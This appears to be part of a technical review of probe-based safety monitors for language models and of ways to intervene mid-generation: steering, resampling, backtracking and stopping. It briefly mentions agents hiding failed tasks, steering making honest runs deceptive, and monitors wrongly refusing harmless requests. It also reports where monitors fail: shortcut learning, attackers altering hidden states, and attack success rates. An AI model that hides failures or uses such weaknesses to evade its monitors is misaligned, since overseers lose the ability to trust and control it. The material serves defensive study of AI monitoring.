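A probe trained to recognise malicious requests can fail badly on requests from another source. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last prompt token's hidden state in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined one collection of malicious prompts with one of benign prompts. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections.

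The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the malicious prompts in two unfamiliar collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of an unfamiliar benign collection, so their main failure was classifying most new material as harmless. The tests used a fixed threshold, and a lower one might have caught some of the missed prompts.

Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned instead of harm. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original collections, and usually more than 95%. A classifier can therefore pass the usual test without understanding the request, though this doesn't show that the probes used the same clues.

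A second control tested that directly. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts with harmless ones and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They also had it paraphrase the harmless versions to change their style. These are the shares of AdvBench prompts that the probes classified correctly, with Alpaca as the benign training set:

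| Version of the prompts | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless words, same structure | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Harmless words, new structure | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The probes classified roughly three-quarters of the harmless versions as malicious until the phrasing changed, apparently because they had learned how AdvBench requests are written. Individual words also caused false positives. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

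Changing the layer or the type of classifier didn't fix the problem. But when the researchers asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe, the models classified at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The models had the information needed to recognise harm, but the probes had learned an easier distinction.

Training on one benign and one malicious collection makes this kind of shortcut likely, because a probe can use almost any difference between the two to separate them. The results are strong evidence against probes trained that way, but a more varied training set might do better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tried another remedy, which was to add an instruction to classify the input and then read the hidden states. This raised AUROC by about 3 points on Gemma, but the paper doesn't claim that the resulting probe detects true harmfulness.

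These probes classify requests rather than forecast answers. But a probe that forecasts answers can learn the same shortcuts, because the hidden states it uses also reflect the wording of the request.

### Technical words in harmless biology

Live monitors have a similar problem with technical vocabulary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that scores every token but is trained with only one label per exchange. Training gives more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. Since the labels don't mark which words are harmful, the probe can reduce its errors by giving high scores to a few technical terms that are common in harmful exchanges.

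*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a probe wrongly flagged a novelist who wanted a believable name for a fictional disease and had suggested "Neo-Ebola". The paper attributes the error partly to the training objective, because the probe had already been trained on plenty of harmless specialist text.

Their remedy makes two changes to training. Both use the average score over a window of 16 tokens:

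1. The score for an exchange is the average of its eight highest windows. A harmful exchange needs several high windows to score well, and even the eight most suspicious windows of a harmless exchange have to stay low.
2. Harmless exchanges incur a penalty if their window scores vary a lot, which discourages isolated peaks.

A new window ends at every token, so the windows overlap. One striking word can appear in 16 of them and raise all eight top scores. The first change therefore doesn't strictly require separate pieces of evidence.

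On biology conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues measured AUROC on a logarithmic scale that covers only false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. The original method scored 65.4, the first change raised this to 78.8, and both changes together raised it to 82.2. Ordinary AUROC rose only from 97.4 to 98.2, because it gives little weight to such low false-alarm rates. They report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false-alarm rate.

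The new method did not eliminate the shortcut. The researchers built 448 harmless prompts around 64 biology terms, in settings such as crossword clues and translation requests, and every probe did worse on them. The new method's AUROC was only 1.5 points higher than the original's on Llama and 2.7 points higher on Qwen3-8B. It still raised false alarms in long professional conversations full of technical terms, and in questions about winning Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. A fine-tuned language model's performance fell by a similar amount on the 448 prompts, so text classifiers can learn the same shortcut.

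### When a probe is still worth having

Probes can be useful even if a text classifier could find the same information. The probe from He and colleagues has about 262,000 weights, while the fine-tuned classifier they compared it with adds about 90 million to a language model. On the same logarithmic scale, the two scored about the same on biology (82.2 and 82.4). The probe did better on chemistry (76.3 against 66.4) and worse on a general set of high-stakes conversations (66.5 against 74.0). It also uses states that the model has already computed, so it can score every token with almost no extra computation.

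Text can also mislead a classifier in ways that affect a probe less. He et al. tested their probe on text in five ciphers. The probe's AUROC was only 61 to 64 before the model learned a cipher and 97 to 99 afterward, even though the probe wasn't retrained. A text classifier that hadn't learned the cipher would have had no useful information in the text.

Other tests use ordinary language with misleading wording. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a request needed in 79% of 220 deliberately misleading cases, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on phrases or sentence embeddings. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested whether the word-count criticism of probes also applies to detecting unsafe content that a safety classifier has missed. Probes caught between 29% and 81% of this content, depending on the classifier and dataset,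 and beat a text-based control by at least 21.6 percentage points in every case.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports probe AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, which includes safe requests with dangerous-sounding words, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The lead was smaller on OR-Bench, a dataset by other authors, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. Jung and colleagues found that probes predicted story events better than predictors based on text embeddings, by 0.04 to 0.09 in average precision, but only for the next event.

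Most of these baselines are weaker than a fine-tuned language model, so the results show that probes use more than surface vocabulary, but not that they beat the best text classifier. Hollinsworth and colleagues likewise describe the results of direct comparisons between probes and text monitors as mixed. Their own tests on models with hidden goals suit probes well, because a true denial and a lie can look the same in text. But attackers can alter hidden states so that a probe misses harm, so relying on a probe alone is risky.

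## What can be done when a warning comes mid-generation?

When a warning comes partway through an answer, a system can steer the model, resample, backtrack, stop, or have a larger monitor check the text. A weak warning can justify a step that would barely disturb a harmless answer, but stopping needs a stronger one. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic, a probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged only 0.05% for refusal. Nearly all the interventions researchers have tested respond to the prompt or to harm that has already begun, so it is unclear how much an earlier warning would add.

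### When is it worth interrupting?

Let p be the probability that an answer will be harmful. Intervening is worthwhile if

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × cost of interrupting a harmless answer

Solving for p gives the lowest risk that justifies the intervention:

p > cost / (cost + harm avoided)

Only the harm avoided counts, and it shrinks as more of the answer reaches the user. In this invented example, a complete harmful answer does 100 units of harm, and losing a harmless answer costs the user 5:

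| Response | Harm avoided | Cost on a harmless answer | Worthwhile above a risk of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with a larger monitor | 90 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Steer the model | 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Stop before the harm starts | 100 | 5 | 4.8% |
| Stop after 80% of the harm | 20 | 5 | 20% |

Early forecasts are less certain, but stopping early also requires less certainty, because there is more harm left to avoid.

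If several responses to a warning pass their thresholds, the system should choose the one with the highest value of p × harm avoided − (1 − p) × loss from a false alarm, where p is the risk of harm. At a risk of 10%, the closer check is worth 8.9 and stopping before the harm is worth 5.5. At 50%, the check is worth 45.0 and stopping is worth 47.5, so the system should stop without a second check. Stopping becomes the better choice at a risk of about 33%.

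The rule needs a real probability, and a probe's raw score often isn't one. If half the training answers were harmful, a well-fitted score of 0.9 means the odds that an answer is harmful are 9 to 1 on that data. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful in live use, the same score means odds of about 9 to 999, or a risk of 0.9%. In the example, that risk would justify a closer check but not steering or stopping.

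The rule also compares acting now only with never acting, but if the harm hasn't started, it may be better to wait a few tokens for a more accurate forecast.

### Checking with a larger monitor

The mildest response is a second check that most users won't notice. In the system that Anthropic describes in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines their scores, taken before the sigmoid:

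final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on production traffic for a month starting in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system normally scores live exchanges without changing what users see. The probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges, and fewer than one in a hundred of those ended in a refusal verdict. If the probe had made the final decision at the same threshold, the system would have refused all 5.5%.

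An earlier Anthropic system, published in 2025, refused 0.38% of traffic and increased computation by about 23%. The new system uses 3.5% of the computation that the earlier classifiers needed, which would put its overhead below 1%.

The drop in refusals doesn't seem to come from the probe, because the same paper lists refusal rates of 0.036% to 0.073% for three systems without one. The probe mainly saves money. The full system costs about a fortieth as much as running one large classifier on every exchange. Hired attackers found one serious weakness in the full system in about 198,000 attempts and two in the single classifier in 226,000. That difference could easily be chance, so it's hard to say which is more secure.

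Anthropic's probe detects harm and isn't meant to forecast it. With ordinary training, its score on a harmless opening would approach the probability that the rest of the text turns harmful. Anthropic wanted a low score there, so it designed a training loss that barely penalises low scores before the harm appears.

Google's probes, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They use only the input, so they classify the prompt and don't predict the answer. In the paper's two-stage design, prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those above an upper threshold are classified as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model. This fits the decision rule, in which a second check is the best option only when the risk is intermediate.

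In Google's tests, the language model handled under 10% of cases. The probe and the language model together made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. These figures come from test sets, not live traffic. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. The changes did little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

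When a larger monitor checks a warning, the warning must come early enough for the check to finish before the predicted output appears. If the check takes half a second, a model that writes 50 tokens a second will write 25 more in that time. The system can pause the answer during the check instead, but then a false alarm delays the user by half a second.

### Steering the rest of the answer

Steering changes what the model writes next and keeps what it has already written. As with SafeSwitch's refusal head, a refusal vector that is always on makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore made the vector conditional:

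- new h = h + α·v, if the condition holds
- new h = h, otherwise

Here v is the refusal vector and α sets its strength. The condition depends on a second vector, c, which represents harmful requests. The system measures the similarity between the hidden state and c, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), and compares it with a threshold. A search over the training data sets the layer, the threshold and which side of the threshold counts as harmful. For Hermes 2 Pro, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the condition held when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

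Lee and colleagues collected hidden states for refusals and compliant openings, and used the main direction of variation between the two groups as v. They found c in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts. With both vectors, Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% of harmful prompts, up from 19.3%, and 2.4% of harmless ones, up from 1.0%.

The harmless prompts were everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset, so false alarms could be much more common on harmless requests about sensitive topics.

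The method checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and then steers every token or none, so it doesn't respond to a warning that comes mid-answer. SafeSwitch's refusal head also depends on an early check. A system could repeat the check as the answer grows, but steering after a warning would affect only later tokens, and any harmful text already generated would remain.

Conditional steering can also be more precise than constant steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested both to make models admit that they don't know an answer, at strengths that had equal side effects on control questions. On questions where the models had given uncertain wrong answers, steering only when triggered by a probe raised such admissions by 29, 25 and 17 percentage points in three models, compared with 25, 12 and 15 points for constant steering.

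### Deciding not to steer

A correct alarm doesn't guarantee that steering will help. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, developed a method called MERA that steers only when calibration data support it. A linear probe first estimates the model's error on a question as w·h. If the estimate is no higher than a target α, MERA leaves the hidden state alone. Otherwise, it makes the smallest change that brings the estimate down to the target:

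v = ((α − w·h) / |w|²) × w

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose w is (3, 4), h is (0.1, 0.15) and the target is 0.4. The estimated error is 0.9, so the change is (−0.5/25) × (3, 4), or (−0.06, −0.08). The new state is (0.04, 0.07), which gives an estimate of 0.4. The change is larger when the original estimate is higher.

Lowering the probe's estimate doesn't necessarily make the answer right. MERA therefore tries several targets on questions with known answers, and steers only if accuracy rises by more than a margin for chance:

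margin = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

K is the number of targets, N is the number of questions, and δ is the accepted risk of a wrong decision. With 10 targets, 1,000 questions and a risk of 1%, accuracy has to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. If no target achieves this, MERA doesn't steer on that task at all. (The formula suits outcomes between 0 and 1. Steering can also turn a right answer wrong, so the change per question runs from −1 to 1, and a strict margin would be twice as wide.)

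Hedström and colleagues reported results for 60 combinations of model, task and scoring method. MERA improved accuracy in 24, left it unchanged in 34 and lowered it very slightly in two. Steering at a fixed strength with a different probe reduced accuracy to zero in six of the combinations.

These were classification and multiple-choice tasks on models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) later tested MERA on toxic text. MERA improved on a standard steering method in every case, but the paper's own method usually preserved more general knowledge for the same reduction in toxicity.

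A false alarm can leave the user with a worse answer and no sign that it was changed. In the study of agents that hide failed tasks, for example, steering made some honest runs deceptive. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for a gentler result by steering towards both refusal and a constructive alternative.

Steering can also stop working partway through a response. According to *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, Llama-3.3-70B sometimes writes something like "wait, that's not right" and returns to the user's request while the steering is still active. Smaller models rarely do this. The experiments steered models off topic, but steering towards refusal also conflicts with the user's request, so large models might resist that too.

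### Discarding and resampling

If the user hasn't seen the text yet, the system can discard it and have the model try again. The new attempt has to start from a point before the risk rose, or it will likely end the same way. In the earlier invented example of an answer that opens with "Sure" and a list of steps, restarting after the list leaves the risk at 92%, while restarting from the beginning returns it to 30%.

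Resampling also selects for harmful answers that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and the system resamples until an answer passes. If each attempt at a prompt has a 30% chance of being harmful, 6% of attempts are harmful and pass, and 66.5% are harmless and pass, so the final answer is harmful 8% of the time. If the chance is 95%, the final answer is harmful 80% of the time, whereas stopping at the first alarm would let a harmful answer through only 19% of the time.

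Larsen's tests suggest that most harmful prompts lead to the same outcome on nearly every run, so an operator should limit the number of attempts and refuse once that limit is reached. ForeSight resamples only the first token, so each failed attempt wastes one token. If a model generates 50 tokens a second and a false alarm comes after 200 tokens, starting again makes the user wait about four seconds longer, but they still get a complete answer.

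### Training a model to backtrack

In backtracking, the model itself triggers the restart. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained two open models to write a special reset token when an answer becomes unsafe. The software removes everything up to that token from the final output, and the model starts again. The rejected text stays in the model's context, which may help it write a safer answer.

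The training had two stages:

1. Zhang and colleagues cut unsafe answers at random points until a safety classifier judged the opening unsafe. The model learned to continue such openings with the reset token and a safe answer, but the training did not reward it for writing the unsafe opening.
2. The model then learned from pairs of responses. It learned to prefer resetting over finishing an unsafe answer, and to prefer finishing a safe answer over resetting and then writing an unsafe one.

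Llama-3-8B reset on 0.2% of harmful prompts after the first training stage and 49.9% after the second. It then gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without backtracking. With random sampling, the rates were 2.8% and 14.4%. The backtracking model was safer with a single attempt than the version without backtracking was when given two attempts and judged on the safer one.

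Many of the resets were probably false alarms, since the ordinary model gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of the prompts. But the backtracking model may start more answers badly because it can take them back. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely removed most of this slowdown and kept safety about the same. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset.

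Backtracking needs no lead time if the system hides the text until the model has finished. In a live chat, the system can delete harmful text from the screen, but the user may already have read it. The training examples teach the model to reset after an unsafe opening, but in one published example it reset after writing only "Sure", before any harmful text. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the timing of the resets with a labeled point where the harmful text starts.

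Determined attackers can still elicit harmful output. One automated attack succeeded against 84% of prompts on the ordinary Llama model and 37% on the backtracking one. An attack designed to prevent resets succeeded 73% and 21% of the time, respectively.

Restarting a long answer because of one bad phrase is wasteful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) describes a model that can go back to any point and replace the text from there. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model names the type of violation and the number of tokens to remove. That paper also reports that an instruction-tuned model trained on data generated with the earlier method's recipe gave significantly worse answers than a standard model.

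### Stopping the answer

Stopping generation is the simplest response, but it is usually the most disruptive for the user when the warning is a false alarm. It also can't undo harm from text the user has already seen. ProbGuard stops jailbroken answers after ten tokens, while Zhao's method stops them later, when harmful text appears.

Zhao's method, SafeProbing, uses the model's output probabilities instead of a classifier on hidden states. At randomly chosen tokens, it appends "Note that this is" to the answer so far and measures the probability the model gives to "illegal and unethical" as the next words. The user never sees the added text. The score is the average negative logarithm of the token probabilities, so a lower score means the phrase is more likely. If the score is below 2.0, equivalent to a typical probability of about 14% or more per token, the method stops the answer and triggers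 a fixed refusal. The checks run on a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model that writes the answer.

In one example, a jailbroken model writes a guide to identity theft. The score is 4.37 after the introduction, 0.16 after instructions for collecting personal details, and 5.29 after a closing paragraph about protecting people. Because the score rises again by the end, checking only the finished answer can miss the harm. Under one type of attack on Qwen2.5-7B, 33% of responses were safe with a final check alone, and 88% were safe with checks on 20% of tokens.

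Across seven jailbreak methods, SafeProbing raised the average share of safe responses from 31.0% to 95.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% on Mistral-7B. Scores for maths and general answer quality barely changed. Checking 20% of tokens made responses take 48% longer, while checking 5% made them take 12% longer and still gave most of the protection.

Operators can also gain time to act by showing text with a short delay. The ToRA monitor's median alarm came 5 tokens after harmful content began. If the display runs 20 tokens behind the model, such an alarm still comes before the user sees any of the harmful content. At 50 tokens a second, the delay is 0.4 seconds. An agent can also wait for the monitor's result before each tool call. When a monitor detects harm this quickly, a forecast adds little protection, although it can still save computation or leave time to redirect the answer.

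### Safety gains and losses on harmless requests

| Method | Model | Effect on harmful requests | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering (Lee and colleagues) | Hermes 2 Pro | Refusals rise from 19.3% to 83.3% | Refusals rise from 1.0% to 2.4% |
| Conditional steering | Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | Refusals rise from 45.8% to 90.7% | Refusals rise from 0% to 2.2% |
| Conditional steering | OLMo SFT 7B | Refusals rise from 53.1% to 86.2% | Refusals rise from 5.2% to 6.0% |
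| Backtracking (Zhang and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | Unsafe answers fall from 5.2% to 1.5% | Helpfulness score rises from 6.68 to 7.12 |
| Backtracking | Gemma-2-2B | Unsafe answers fall from 10.8% to 6.1% | Helpfulness score falls from 5.20 to 4.96 |
| SafeProbing (Zhao) | Qwen2.5-7B | Safe responses to jailbreaks rise from 31.0% to 95.1% | 18 wrongful refusals on XSTest |
| SafeProbing | Mistral-7B | Safe responses to jailbreaks rise from 12.3% to 98.2% | 11 wrongful refusals on XSTest |
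| Probe and larger classifier (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | At most 0.05% of live traffic refused |

The last column mixes easy and hard tests. If Zhao used all 250 of XSTest's safe but dangerous-sounding questions, 18 refusals would be 7%, but ordinary traffic contains few such questions. Anthropic's 0.05% covers all traffic and includes any correct refusals.

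None of the methods in the table was tested with an alarm raised before the marked start of the unwanted behavior. Li and colleagues came closest when they steered agents that hide failed tasks, but they could choose which steps to score only after each run had ended.

A direct test could use answers that open with a long safe stretch and have a label marking where the harmful text begins. Researchers would intervene at the monitor's first alarm, then measure how much harm this avoided and how much it damaged harmless answers. They would also need to intervene at random points equally far from the start of the harmful text, because steering or resampling might help regardless of what triggers it.
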